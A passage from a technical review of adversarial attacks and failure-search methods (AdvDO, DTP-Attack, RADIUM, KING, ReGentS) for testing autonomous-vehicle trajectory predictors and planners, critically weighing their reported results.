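A path can stay within the limits and still be implausible, such as one where a car alternates between accelerating and braking several times a second. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the paths from their own attack changed acceleration frequently. A simple threshold on the variance of acceleration detected 88% of those paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. AdvDO has no term that penalizes rapid changes of control, and Cao and colleagues do not report testing whether a similar detector would catch its paths.

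The altered path may also be a different manoeuvre. In one scene, the search attack made a car that had been driving straight ahead swerve left. A predictor that then forecasts a left turn has not made a mistake. To measure such changes, Cao and colleagues estimated how strongly the adversary's path affects the planning of vehicles within 5 m, and compared this with the estimate for the original path. The change was 2.33 for the search attack and 1.34 for the stronger version of AdvDO.

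Cao and colleagues also showed 50 of AdvDO's paths, drawn on maps with lanes and crossings, to five people with driving licences. On average, the participants judged that 2.2 of the paths broke traffic rules (standard deviation 1.3). This supports the claim that the paths are mostly legal. It is weaker evidence that they look natural, because a car can drive strangely without breaking a rule and a drawing hides most changes of speed. The participants apparently rated no unaltered paths for comparison.

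### From wrong predictions to crashes

To test whether wrong predictions lead to crashes, Cao and colleagues connected the predictor to two planners. One follows rules and keeps the ego vehicle in the centre of its lane. The other can leave the lane and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimizes a short stretch of future driving. In open loop, the ego vehicle followed a single six-second plan. In closed loop, it replanned every half-second, and AdvDO attacked six consecutive predictions. The table gives the number of scenes out of 150.

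| Planner | Crashes, open loop | Crashes, closed loop | Off road, open loop | Off road, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | 12 | – | – |
| MPC | 10 | 7 | 43 | 23 |

The rule-based planner cannot leave the road, but it crashed more than the MPC planner. Cao and colleagues attribute the extra crashes to its inability to dodge oncoming cars. The MPC planner often ended up off the road, which can be just as dangerous.

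Crashes drop from open to closed loop partly because the planner replans, so a wrong prediction controls the ego vehicle for only half a second. The attack also becomes harder when one path has to mislead several predictions. Zhang and colleagues measured this on the Apolloscape dataset. An attack on a single prediction raised the average error by 239%, while one sustained over three seconds, the same length as in the closed-loop test, raised it by 142%. The share of predictions off by more than half a lane width fell from 54% to 22%. For the MPC planner, the drop from 10 crashes to 7 is too small to interpret.

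All other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. In one example, the ego vehicle stopped because of a wrong prediction, and a car that could not brake because it was following a recording hit it from behind. An attentive driver might have avoided the collision, so replay can inflate the number of crashes. Cao and colleagues also give no crash counts for the same planners without an attack. A planner can hit a replayed car or leave the road even when it isn't attacked, especially an MPC planner that went off the road in 43 scenes, so the table does not show how many of these failures the attack caused.

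The attack mainly disrupts predictions of the adversary's path. For AgentFormer, the measured effect was 8.12 m on the adversary's predicted path and 2.03 m on those of other vehicles. It therefore seems harder to make the ego vehicle misjudge a third car, a case that Cao and colleagues illustrate.

### Transfer and adversarial training

An attacker without access to the predictor can try paths computed for a different one. AdvDO's paths kept at least 77% of their effect when transferred between versions of the same network with and without a map. They also worked to some extent between AgentFormer and Trajectron++. Zhang and colleagues found that paths computed for other predictors had only about 16% of their original effect on Trajectron++, compared with over 60% on FQA, a simpler network.

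Retraining AgentFormer on AdvDO's paths reduced its error under attack from 3.39 to 2.54 m, which reversed about 54% of the increase the attack had caused. But the share of off-road predictions on unaltered data rose from 4.7% to 8.1%. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, later reduced this harm to performance on unaltered data. Predictors such as AgentFormer draw random numbers to produce several possible futures, which makes the gradient noisy, so they computed the attack from the mean of that random input. They also trained on unaltered and attacked data together and added realistic variations of the recorded paths. In their tests, this improved AgentFormer's performance under attack by 46% and worsened it on unaltered data by 3%.

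### Keeping the original future reachable

AdvDO changes the adversary's observed path but measures the prediction error against its original future path. Suppose the adversary slows down by 0.5 m/s over the observed 1.5 seconds, which leaves it less than 40 cm behind its original position. A predictor that correctly extended the new speed would place it an average of 2 m from its original positions over the next six seconds. This would count as a large error, although the predictor had made no mistake. Fixing the adversary's state at the moment of prediction prevents this, and for AgentFormer it reduces the increase in error from 1.56 to 0.40 m. Cao and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that predictors depend heavily on the current state, but some of it may come from measuring the error against the original path.

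Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) address the problem by optimizing the adversary's future controls along with the observed ones. A penalty keeps both parts of the path close to the original:

```
penalty = −ln( 0.9 m − distance from the original path )
```

Unlike AdvDO's deviation term, this penalty grows without limit as the distance approaches 0.9 m, and the optimizer halves any step that would cross that threshold. The adversary must therefore still be able to complete its original manoeuvre, such as a left turn. This version of the bicycle model also detects reversing, which would appear as an impossibly tight turn in a simpler calculation.

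They attacked Trajectron++ using 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. The predictor took as input 1.2 seconds of positions, sampled ten times per second, and predicted the next 1.2 seconds.

| What the attack changes | Average prediction error | Average acceleration along the observed path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Observed positions | 4.045 m | 53 m/s² |
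| Observed positions, search attack | 3.073 m | 49 m/s² |
| Observed controls | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Observed and future controls | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Attacks on positions require accelerations of about five times gravity, although they look the most powerful. At ten positions per second, moving one position by 25 cm already changes the acceleration there by 50 m/s². The search attack's limits did little to prevent such accelerations, partly because the dataset includes collisions with extreme accelerations. With the future constrained, the error is only 13.5 cm above its normal value. However, the constraint also shrank the largest shift in the observed path from 84 to 15 cm, which weakens any attack. It is therefore unclear from the table how much of the 1.030 m came from comparing predictions with an unreachable future.

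Later results suggest that the effect is not always small. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of attack to recordings from German roundabouts. Shifts of at most 25 cm raised Trajectron++'s average error from 0.116 to 4.989 m, but raised that of another predictor, ADAPT, only from 0.537 to 0.655 m. Averaging Trajectron++'s predictions over 20 randomly shifted copies of the observed path reduced its error under attack to 1.405 m, but tripled its error on unaltered data. The same defence hardly helped on the simulator's left turns.

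The 2025 paper also introduces an attack that does aim for the ego vehicle. The adversary's future path leads to a collision, while its observed path is chosen to leave the prediction unchanged. About 72% of the resulting paths hit the ego vehicle's recorded path, with observed positions at most 7 cm from the original on average. Schumann and colleagues see this as a dangerous weakness, since the prediction shows no sign of a collision 1.2 seconds before a possible impact. But when two drivers have behaved almost identically so far, no predictor can identify the one about to turn into the ego vehicle's path. The result may reflect the limits of prediction more than a fault in Trajectron++. The test also included no planner that could have reacted.

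### Searching with yes-or-no answers

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) searches without a gradient or a vehicle model. It needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether an altered path pushes the prediction past a chosen threshold, such as 2 m to the left. It starts from a randomly altered path that passes this test, usually far from the original. It then repeatedly takes a random sideways step, which keeps the distance from the original roughly constant, followed by a step towards the original. It accepts each step only if the answer is still yes. In one example, the distance measure fell from 9.48 to 1.20 m within 24 queries and reached 0.29 m after about 2,000.

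With up to 1,000 queries per scene, DTP-Attack produced the intended false manoeuvre in 76% to 81% of cases for predictors without a map, and in 41% for Trajectron++ with a map. The method is practical without gradients partly because an observed path in these datasets has only four or six positions. Li and colleagues compared it only with other black-box attacks, so their results do not show how it compares with attacks that use gradients.

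It requires less access than AdvDO, but still a considerable amount. Someone has to compute the yes-or-no answer from the predicted positions and the adversary's true future, and an observer who sees only how the ego vehicle drives has neither of these.

Li and colleagues argue that paths close to the original are realistic. The 2025 results contradict this as a general rule, since position shifts averaging under 20 cm required accelerations of around 50 m/s². The problem is milder in Li and colleagues' datasets, where positions are spaced more widely, and they check feasibility when counting successful false manoeuvres. The check comes from *SA-Attack* (2024), which searches for harmful path shapes without constraints and then has a simulated vehicle follow them to produce a drivable path. DTP-Attack counts an infeasible path as a failure, whereas AdvDO's vehicle model keeps the search from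 producing one. Neither Li and colleagues nor Schumann and colleagues tested whether the wrong predictions they induced make a planner crash, so AdvDO's replayed scenes remain the more direct evidence on that point.

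## RADIUM: sampling many failures with gradients

KING and AdvDO each follow a gradient from one starting scene to one result. The search can stop at a local optimum, as L-BFGS often did in the KING experiments. Even if it finds a crash, repeating the run from the same scene should produce much the same one, because KING's updates contain no randomness. Random starting points help only if they lead to different failures. If one kind of crash is much easier to reach than the others, most runs will end in it, and a planner retrained on the results may learn to avoid few other kinds.

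*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) replaces the search for a single worst case with random sampling. Its method draws many sets of conditions, favoring those that are likely to occur and under which the system does badly. RADIUM, short for "Robustness via Adversarial Diversity using MCMC", also repairs the system as it finds failures.

### The target distribution

Write φ for the environment parameters, such as the actions of the other cars, and θ for the parameters of the policy, the learned controller that drives the ego vehicle or another robot. The tester supplies a prior p₀(φ), a probability density for how likely each set of conditions is. The cost J(θ, φ) rises as the system does worse, the reverse of the collision costs in earlier sections, and J* is the level that counts as a failure. RADIUM samples from

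```
p(φ) ∝ p₀(φ) · exp( −[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊ )

[z]₊ = z             if z > 0
       exp(z) − 1    otherwise
```

This resembles Bayesian inference, with p₀ as the tester's belief about φ before learning that a failure occurred and p as the belief afterwards. Each unit by which J falls short of J* divides the density by e. Above J*, greater severity multiplies the density by at most e, so which failures appear depends largely on the prior. An earlier version, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), had no threshold and multiplied the prior by exp(J), so raising J by 10 units multiplied a failure's weight by about 22,000.

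The units of J strongly affect which samples are drawn. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses an example with a single parameter φ that follows a standard normal distribution and causes a failure beyond 5 in either direction. Suppose J = k|φ| and J* = 5k. With k = 1, the density peaks at φ = ±1, so nearly all samples are harmless. With k = 10, it peaks just beyond ±5, but the density midway between the peaks is about 10¹⁶ times lower. A steeper J therefore makes the samples real failures but also isolates the different kinds of failure from one another.

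### One gradient-guided step

RADIUM samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the parameter space at random so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. The gradient-based version uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. With step size h and a vector w of independent standard normal numbers, each step is

```
propose:   φ′ = φ + h ∇log p(φ) + √(2h) w
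accept with probability  min( 1, p(φ′) q(φ|φ′) / ( p(φ) q(φ′|φ) ) )

q(b|a) = exp( −‖b − a − h ∇log p(a)‖² / (4h) )
```

If the test rejects φ′, the chain stays at φ for another step. The gradient of log p has one part that pulls φ back towards likely conditions and another, ∇J, that pushes it towards failure. Once J exceeds J*, the second part is multiplied by exp(J* − J), so it does little to push φ towards a worse crash.

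Without the noise w, the proposal would be plain gradient ascent. With h = 0.001, the noise changes each parameter by about 0.045 per step, as much as a gradient of 45 would. Over 100 steps, a steady gradient of only 4.5 moves a parameter as far as the noise does, because the gradient's effect grows in proportion to the number of steps and the noise's effect grows with the square root. The noise carries the chain across shallow dips and spreads the samples around each peak.

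The accept-or-reject test corrects for the finite step size. Without it, errors accumulate from step to step, as *Nonconvex sampling with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (2019) explains. Because the test compares actual costs at both points, a wrong gradient slows the chain but does not change the distribution it converges to, as long as the proposal and both q terms use the same calculated gradient. Plain descent has no such protection against the estimator bias described earlier. In principle, a tester could use KING's direct path as the gradient and use closed-loop runs to decide which proposals to accept.

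The gradient-free version of RADIUM sets the gradient to zero, which turns the step into random-walk Metropolis–Hastings. The two q terms then cancel, so the test uses only p(φ′)/p(φ). This version works with any simulator that returns a cost, but its proposals have no preferred direction.

### Gradual tempering

To keep the chains from settling on one kind of failure too early, Dawson and colleagues start from the prior and introduce the cost gradually. They multiply the exponent by τ, which rises over N rounds:

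```
p(φ) ∝ p₀(φ) · exp( −τ [J* − J(θ, φ)]₊ ),     τ = 1 − exp(−α i / N)  in round i
```

With α = 5, τ is 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds, 0.92 halfway through and 0.99 at the end. In the one-parameter example with k = 10, τ = 0.1 puts the peaks at ±1, and the density between them is only 39% lower than at the peaks, so chains can still cross. As τ grows, the peaks move outwards, and the chains on each side move with them.

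This works well here because the example is symmetric. In general, the peaks may separate before the right share of chains has reached each one. Chehab, Korba and colleagues (2024) study the same kind of interpolation, without the accept-or-reject test, in *Provable Convergence and Limitations of Geometric Tempering for Langevin Dynamics*. For a normal prior and a target with two equal peaks a distance m apart, they prove that the sampling time must grow exponentially with m², whatever the schedule. Their lower bound on the error disappears only after about 4,000 units of time for m = 30, and after about 10²² for m = 60. They also give a target that is easy to sample directly but takes exponentially longer to sample with tempering. Dawson and Fan found that none of their test problems needed tempering.

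### Repairing the policy between searches

A repaired policy may no longer fail under the conditions that the sampler found earlier, while other weaknesses remain. RADIUM therefore keeps a population of n policies and n failures, and updates both in every round. It first samples policies from

```
p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ; θ₀) · exp( −(τ/n) Σᵢ [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊ )
```

and then samples new failures against those policies. The prior p₀(θ; θ₀) favours policies close to the original θ₀. After the last round, RADIUM returns the most probable policy along with the current failures.

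Dawson and colleagues object that KING, which skips the renderer during backpropagation, cannot repair a policy that drives from images. Hanselmann and colleagues did improve AIM-BEV, but they did so by training it to imitate an expert that could handle the generated scenes. RADIUM needs no expert because its sampler adjusts the network's weights to lower the cost function directly.

Dawson and colleagues also derive a formula for the policies that the alternation should produce in the long run with a population of one. It gives more weight to policies that avoid failure. The derivation assumes that the two sampling steps together sample from a single joint distribution, which is true only if J is the sum of a function of θ and a function of φ. A cost that depends on how a particular policy handles a particular scene does not have this form, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

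### The driving tasks

RADIUM's gradient passes through the vehicle dynamics, the renderer and the policy, so it includes the indirect path that KING leaves out. CARLA does not provide these derivatives, so Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator and a simple renderer in JAX, an automatic differentiation library. The ego vehicle receives its own speed and colour and depth images from a front camera. The variable φ describes the uncertain actions of the other vehicles.

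| | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Overtake two cars | Get through crossing traffic |
| Environment parameters | 20 | 30 |
| Policy parameters | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Time per run, no gradient | 0.70 s | 2.22 s |
| Time per run, with gradient | 1.72 s | 6.65 s |

These searches are small compared with KING's, which cover 160 to 640 controls. The tests measure how often the repaired policy fails in 1,000 scenes drawn from the prior. On the camera tasks, which also include a drone and a robot arm, both versions of RADIUM produced policies with low failure rates, and the gradient-based version did better on some tasks. An ordinary method that alternates gradient descent on the policy with a gradient search for its worst case did no better than a black-box method based on reinforcement learning. Dawson and colleagues suspect that objects hiding one another in the images make the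 gradients unreliable. They think the accept-or-reject test protects RADIUM from the resulting large steps.

The comparison favours gradients in two ways. Every method had the same number of samples, although a highway run takes 2.5 times as long with gradients and an intersection run takes 3 times as long. Only the gradient-based version of RADIUM ended with "quenching", a few rounds of descent without noise, so the gradient is not the only difference between the two versions.

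The clearest driving result comes from the highway task. Repairing the policy with the gradient-based version reduced its failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in 1,000 simulated runs. On a one-tenth-scale car, the failure rate fell from 25% (5 crashes in 20 trials) to 5% (1 in 20), which is the basis for the claim that RADIUM makes the policy five times safer. If the original and repaired policies were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The hardware trials do show that some failures found in the simple simulator also happen to a physical car.

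### Ten times lower cost, half the iterations

Dawson and colleagues state that differentiable simulation yields solutions with up to 10 times lower cost and needs up to 2 times fewer iterations than gradient-free techniques. Dawson and Fan had already made both claims in 2023, when their tests covered teams of search robots, drone formations in wind, electricity networks, a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system, and a robot arm pushing objects, but no driving. In the later paper, too, Dawson and colleagues point to faster convergence with gradients on the search, drone and network tasks.

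The figures therefore provide little evidence about adversarial traffic. Halving the number of iterations would not save time on the two driving tasks, because each iteration takes 2.5 to 3 times as long with gradients. Gradients could still help in spaces with many more dimensions, such as the drone task's wind field, which has 1,280 parameters.

### When the theory favours gradients

Dawson and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the number of steps the gradient-based sampler needs to converge grows no faster than the square of the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient of the cost must change by at most L per unit of distance, and the logarithm of the prior must curve downwards at a rate of at least m, with m > L, outside a ball of radius R.

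For a normal prior with standard deviation σ, m is 1/σ² everywhere. If this exceeds L, the prior's curvature outweighs the cost's everywhere, and the target has only one peak. The guarantee then covers only cases without the separate failure modes that motivated RADIUM. Other priors, such as a uniform distribution with smoothed edges, allow several peaks inside the ball, but the full bound on the number of steps contains the factor exp(40LR²), which exceeds 10¹⁷ when LR² = 1. The actual number of steps may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

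*Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) provides the underlying result. For some functions with many local optima, any optimizer needs exponentially many steps in the number of dimensions to find the global optimum, while sampling needs only polynomially many as long as LR² grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of dimensions. But a tester who wants one crash does not need the worst one, so plain descent may still be faster. The theorem also gives no lower bound for gradient-free sampling, so the evidence that gradients speed up RADIUM is experimental.

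Smoothness is hard to verify. Rigid contact violates it, as does a planner that switches abruptly to emergency braking. Blurring the scene and rounding its shapes make the renderer smoother, but the tested scene then differs slightly from the original. With large discontinuities, the sampler remains correct in the long run, but using gradients may no longer save time.

### How much of the failure space the samples cover

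An MCMC sampler eventually visits every region that the target allows, but no finite run can show that it has missed nothing. Chains that agree may all have missed the same failure. Small populations make misses more likely, and RADIUM used 5 or 10 failures at a time on the drone, search and network tasks. If one kind of crash accounts for 5% of the target's probability, 10 independent samples include it only 40% of the time.

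RADIUM's tests also measure diversity only indirectly, through the safety of the repaired policies. Delecki and colleagues measured coverage directly, as how much of the space lies close to a sampled failure. In one of their tasks, a rule-based car approaches a pedestrian, and the sampler varies the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's sensor noise. They ran 20 gradient-guided chains of 1,000 samples each, because a single chain might keep sampling one kind of failure, and reported better coverage than with black-box methods. A stricter test compares the samples with the true distribution of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) made this comparison for a generative model trained on failures, which scored 0.89 on a measure of agreement, against 0.64 for the cross-entropy method, an older sampling technique. The comparison requires enough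 failures from ordinary random simulation, and a good planner fails too rarely to provide them.

Sampling failures in proportion to their probability also favours common ones by design. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), crashes with cars from one branch of an intersection were so frequent that they dominated the training data, and the model missed crashes with cars from the other branches.

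Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, show the trade-off on a commercial truck planner. They changed where the truck perceived a car that was cutting in, using two methods that did not need gradients through the planner. A reinforcement learning search caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but its failures tended to follow a single pattern. A diffusion-based sampler caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, nine in total, but with much more probable disturbances. Random simulation found none in 2,000 runs. They also describe the sampler's failures as more diverse, though nine collisions is a small sample.

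All these probabilities depend on the prior. If the prior gives every control an independent normal distribution, a car that alternates between accelerating and braking is exactly as likely as one that accelerates steadily by the same amounts. If it gives almost no weight to drivers who run red lights, the sampler will rarely propose one. Dawson and Fan call the need for a known prior a notable limitation. Warner and colleagues avoid estimating real sensor noise by using the largest position errors that a safety requirement would permit. A tester can do this for a sensor that has a specification, but other drivers have none, so a prior over their behaviour has to come from recorded traffic or the tester's judgement.

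## ReGentS: KING on recorded traffic

A gradient search can also start from recorded traffic, so that the optimizer only has to alter paths that human drivers took. Yin and colleagues, from the car-parts company Valeo, reran KING on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which consists of nine-second recordings of city driving. KING caused crashes in a much smaller share of these scenes than in CARLA. The team studied how its searches went wrong and created ReGentS by adding a few rules to prevent the most common faults.

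Each scene contains up to 32 road users. With two controls per road user at each of about 80 time steps, a full scene has roughly 5,000 numbers to optimize, compared with at most 640 in KING's experiments.

### What Waymax can differentiate

Waymax moves its vehicles with a bicycle model and runs entirely in JAX, so Yin and colleagues could simulate traffic and compute gradients in the same program. KING needed a separate differentiable model to approximate CARLA's vehicle dynamics.

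However, only part of Waymax has useful derivatives. Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, trained driving policies by backpropagating through Waymax and found that the derivatives of a vehicle's future positions with respect to its own controls are useful. The derivatives with respect to the road map or the traffic lights are zero, because the bicycle model uses neither. A simulated car moves the same way whether the light is red or green, and two cars that collide pass through each other. Waymax detects collisions and departures from the road, but only as yes-or-no results, which have no useful gradient.

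A crash search therefore needs its own cost function. Yin and colleagues used the one from KING, with the distance between bounding boxes as its main term. The dataset has no map of the drivable area, which is needed to compute the off-road penalty, so they rebuilt one from the road boundaries.

Researchers who use Waymax for planning face the same gap. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) also replaces the yes-or-no checks with differentiable ones. *Dream to Drive* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2025) represents each car as a two-dimensional Gaussian and measures how much two Gaussians overlap. For parallel cars 2 m wide, this overlap falls to 0.2% of its maximum when their sides touch, and to less than a millionth when there is a 1 m gap. This measure can push apart cars that have already collided, but it gives almost no signal to an adversary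 still 20 m away.

Nachkov and colleagues also had to change the bicycle model. Waymax stores velocity as two components and computes speed as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a stopped car, the derivative of this root is zero divided by zero, which can make gradients undefined throughout the backward pass, so they added a small constant under the root. To keep headings within a single full turn, they also replaced the simulator's remainder operation with a two-argument arctangent, which has continuous derivatives.

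Yin and colleagues describe their gradient as exact, unlike KING's, which leaves out the indirect path. The difference may be small in practice, because their planner receives a rasterized grid. An ordinary rasterizer has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the exact gradient would equal the gradient along the direct path alone. They do not say whether they made the rasterizer differentiable, or which gradient they used when they reran KING.

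### Recovering controls from recordings

Like AdvDO, ReGentS recovers the missing controls by running a bicycle model backwards. In the Waymax version, which Fu and colleagues give in full, the recorded speeds and headings determine the acceleration a and curvature κ at step t:

```
a(t) = ( v(t+1) − v(t) ) / dt
κ(t) = ( direction of travel at t+1 − ψ(t) ) / ( v(t) dt + ½ a(t) dt² )
```

The recordings have ten steps per second, so dt is 0.1 s and both formulas magnify measurement errors. A 0.1 m/s error in one speed changes the acceleration by 1 m/s². A one-degree error in the direction of travel changes the curvature by 0.017 per metre at 10 m/s, equivalent to a sideways acceleration of 1.7 m/s². At 1 m/s, the same error changes the curvature by 0.17 per metre, more than half of the Waymax limit.

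Such noise is well documented. Nachkov and colleagues (2025) found that the recorded velocity at the first simulated step does not point exactly along the recorded heading. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), in *V-Max*, a toolkit for training driving policies in Waymax, scored the recorded human driving for comfort. Only 40% of the drives passed, largely because jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, took unrealistic values. With jerk removed from the score, 82% passed.

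Controls recovered in this way can still reproduce the path well. When Fu and colleagues drove the ego vehicle with them, it stayed within 4 cm of its recorded positions on average. Errors in successive steps largely cancel, because a speed reading that is too high makes one acceleration too high and the next too low. The controls therefore work better for replay than as a record of what the driver did. AdvDO reduces this problem by penalizing extreme dynamics when it fits the controls, while Yin and colleagues leave it to future work.

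### The wrong car and the wrong moment

KING's cost averages each adversary's distance to the ego vehicle over the run and keeps only the lowest average. Each update brings the selected car closer on average, so it usually remains selected for the rest of the search, a problem Yin and colleagues call the minimum trap. In one of their scenes, the optimizer kept working on a stopped vehicle, while a car turning at the intersection received no gradient from this cost term, even though it could have caused an avoidable crash. The problem was less likely in KING's original scenes, where a rule-based driver had sent at most four adversaries along routes near the ego vehicle's.

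Averaging over time causes a different fault. In another scene, an adversary approaches the ego vehicle at an intersection and is about to turn right. The best chance of a crash comes before the turn, but the average also includes the seconds afterwards, when the adversary is driving away. Those later positions respond most strongly to changes in the controls, so they strongly influence the gradient, which steers the adversary back towards the ego vehicle. Yin and colleagues point out that it would be simpler to optimize only the part of the path before the intersection.

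### Why a car ahead steers away

The steering gradient can also point in an unhelpful direction. Suppose the ego vehicle drives straight and the adversary starts G metres ahead in the same lane, with its heading turned by an angle θ to the left. While the ego vehicle covers E metres, the adversary covers D metres in a straight line. The distance between their centres is then given by

```
distance² = (G − E)² + 2 (G − E) D cos θ + D²
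```

Until the ego vehicle reaches the adversary's starting point, G − E is positive and the distance is greatest at θ = 0. The adversary's heading determines where it ends up on a circle around its starting point, and the point straight ahead is the farthest from the ego vehicle. Turning either way therefore shortens the distance, so if the adversary already points slightly left, gradient descent turns it further left, away from the ego vehicle's path.

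Suppose, with invented numbers, that both cars travel at 10 m/s for two seconds and the adversary starts 40 m ahead. The final distance is 40 cos(θ/2) metres. The table shows plain gradient descent on θ with a step size of 0.1, starting from an offset of one degree.

| Updates | Heading offset | Sideways distance from the ego vehicle's line | Distance gained compared with driving straight | Gain from one more degree |
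|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1° | 0.35 m | 0.2 cm | 0.3 cm |
| 1 | 2° | 0.70 m | 0.6 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 2 | 4° | 1.40 m | 2.4 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 3 | 8° | 2.78 m | 9.7 cm | 2.4 cm |

Each update doubles the offset, which increases the gradient. After three updates the adversary is almost 3 m to the side of the ego vehicle's line but only 10 cm closer. Braking at 1 m/s² for the same two seconds would have brought it 2 m closer and kept it in the lane. The acceleration gradient does push toward braking, but Adam rescales the gradient of each control separately, so the tiny steering gradient produces nearly full-size updates.

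Yin and colleagues found the same pattern by plotting the gradients for adversaries placed all around an ego vehicle. The steering gradient pointed away from the ego vehicle's path when the adversary was in a wedge-shaped zone ahead. The wedge was as wide as the angle between the two vehicles' headings, and each update increased that angle, which widened the zone. On recorded data the headings are never perfectly aligned, so measurement noise alone can start the process. In one scene, the adversary could have caused a crash by slowing down, but it made unnecessary turns and hit another vehicle instead.

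Once the ego vehicle passes the adversary's starting point, G − E becomes negative. Driving straight now gives the shortest distance, so the gradient turns the adversary back towards the ego vehicle's line. If this happens partway through a run, the time average includes both cases. When two cars drive at equal speed with a small heading offset, the result depends on how long the run lasts compared with the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the adversary's starting point. If the run lasts between 1 and 1.5 times as long, the gradient turns the adversary away early in the run and back later. In an eight-second run at 10 m/s, this affects adversaries that start about 53 to 80 m ahead. This reversal may help explain why Yin and colleagues observed paths that swing left and then right.

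The formula also covers a car behind the ego vehicle, for which G is negative from the start. Driving in line with the ego vehicle then always minimizes the distance, and the acceleration gradient makes the car speed up. The steering gradient counteracts any move to the side, so the car is unlikely to overtake and tends to hit the ego vehicle from behind. Yin and colleagues consider such crashes of little use for training, because a planner in dense traffic can hardly avoid them.

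These faults come from combining a distance cost with a vehicle model, so other methods may share them. Yin and colleagues expect similar problems in diffusion models that generate controls and use the same gradient to guide them towards a crash.

### Rules instead of a new cost

ReGentS keeps KING's cost function but changes which adversaries the optimizer may use and how it may steer them. It cancels the steering update for an adversary that spends more than a set share of the time steps in the diverging zone. A car is in this zone if it is ahead of the ego vehicle and its direction from the ego vehicle lies between the two vehicles' headings. In the numerical example, this direction is exactly half the heading offset, so the rule would apply and the optimizer could change only the acceleration. ReGentS checks only cars within 22.5 degrees of straight ahead whose headings differ from the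 ego vehicle's by less than 22.5 degrees.

It also excludes all static vehicles from the search, along with vehicles that spend most of the original scene in a 45-degree sector centred directly behind the ego vehicle.

These rules don't fix some of the faults. The cost still averages over time, so it can pull a departing car back. Removing static cars prevents the worst cases of the minimum trap, but the search can still settle on a moving car that can't reach the ego vehicle. A soft minimum over adversaries would give several cars a gradient at once, but Yin and colleagues don't test one.

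Hand-written exclusions also remove dangers that a planner should be able to handle. Because static cars are excluded, the search cannot make a driver pull out of a parking space or move off against a red light. At 20 m behind the ego vehicle, the rear sector extends more than 8 m to each side, enough to cover two neighbouring lanes. This excludes a driver who spends most of the recording there but could overtake and cut in sharply. Cancelling the steering update can also prevent a cut-in by a car that is drifting slightly outwards when the search begins.

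Some rear-end crashes are partly the ego vehicle's fault, for example when its planner brakes hard for no reason. A search that excludes the cars behind is less likely to expose such braking. The rule does not affect crashes in which the ego vehicle hits a car ahead, the kind of rear-end collision that Hanselmann and colleagues list among KING's useful results.

The alternative is to let the search use every car and sort the crashes afterwards, as Hanselmann and colleagues did with their rule-based expert. Charraut and colleagues use a measure from nuPlan, a planning benchmark, that separates collisions the ego vehicle caused from unavoidable ones. PDM, a rule-based planner, had a collision rate of 4.70% on ordinary recorded scenes but caused a collision in only 1.11% of them. Most of its collisions would therefore be misleading evidence of bad driving, which supports the concern behind the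 rear-end rule. Sorting afterwards wastes computing time on unusable crashes but keeps the unusual ones that a fixed sector rules out. ReGentS includes no such check, so some of its remaining crashes, such as head-on collisions, may also be unavoidable.

### The test on 200 scenes

Yin and colleagues compared KING and ReGentS on 200 scenes from the dataset's validation set. The ego vehicle's planner was a version of AIM-BEV that they trained on Waymo data to imitate human driving. The success rate covers only the scenes in which this planner did not crash before the search, while the other figures cover all 200.

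| | Original scenes | After KING | After ReGentS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the search | – | 48.99% | 60.40% |
| Ego vehicle crashes | 25.50% | 59.00% | 69.50% |
| Route completed | 88.05% | 73.68% | 71.06% |
| Driving score | 74.20 | 56.19 | 50.78 |

The planner crashed in 51 of the original scenes. In the remaining 149, KING caused a crash in 73 and ReGentS in 90. If the samples were independent, the difference of 17 scenes would be about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. Both methods ran on the same scenes, which probably makes the evidence somewhat stronger, but Yin and colleagues do not report how many scenes only one method succeeded in. Adding the 51 original crashes would give totals of 124 and 141, but the reported crash rates correspond to 118 and 139, so the changed traffic apparently prevented a few of the original crashes.

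ReGentS succeeded more often than KING although it had fewer cars to choose from, which suggests that KING spent many of its iterations on cars that could not produce a crash. Yin and colleagues did not remove the rules one at a time, so the test does not show which rule helped. They give no count of rear-end crashes or swinging paths for either method, so the only evidence that ReGentS produces more realistic driving is a few example scenes. In one, KING tries to start a stopped car, while ReGentS uses an oncoming car to cause a head-on collision. In another, KING produces a rear-end crash and ReGentS produces a collision during a merge. Yin and colleagues describe the generated crashes as useful for fine-tuning planners but did not retrain one.

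#### A weak planner

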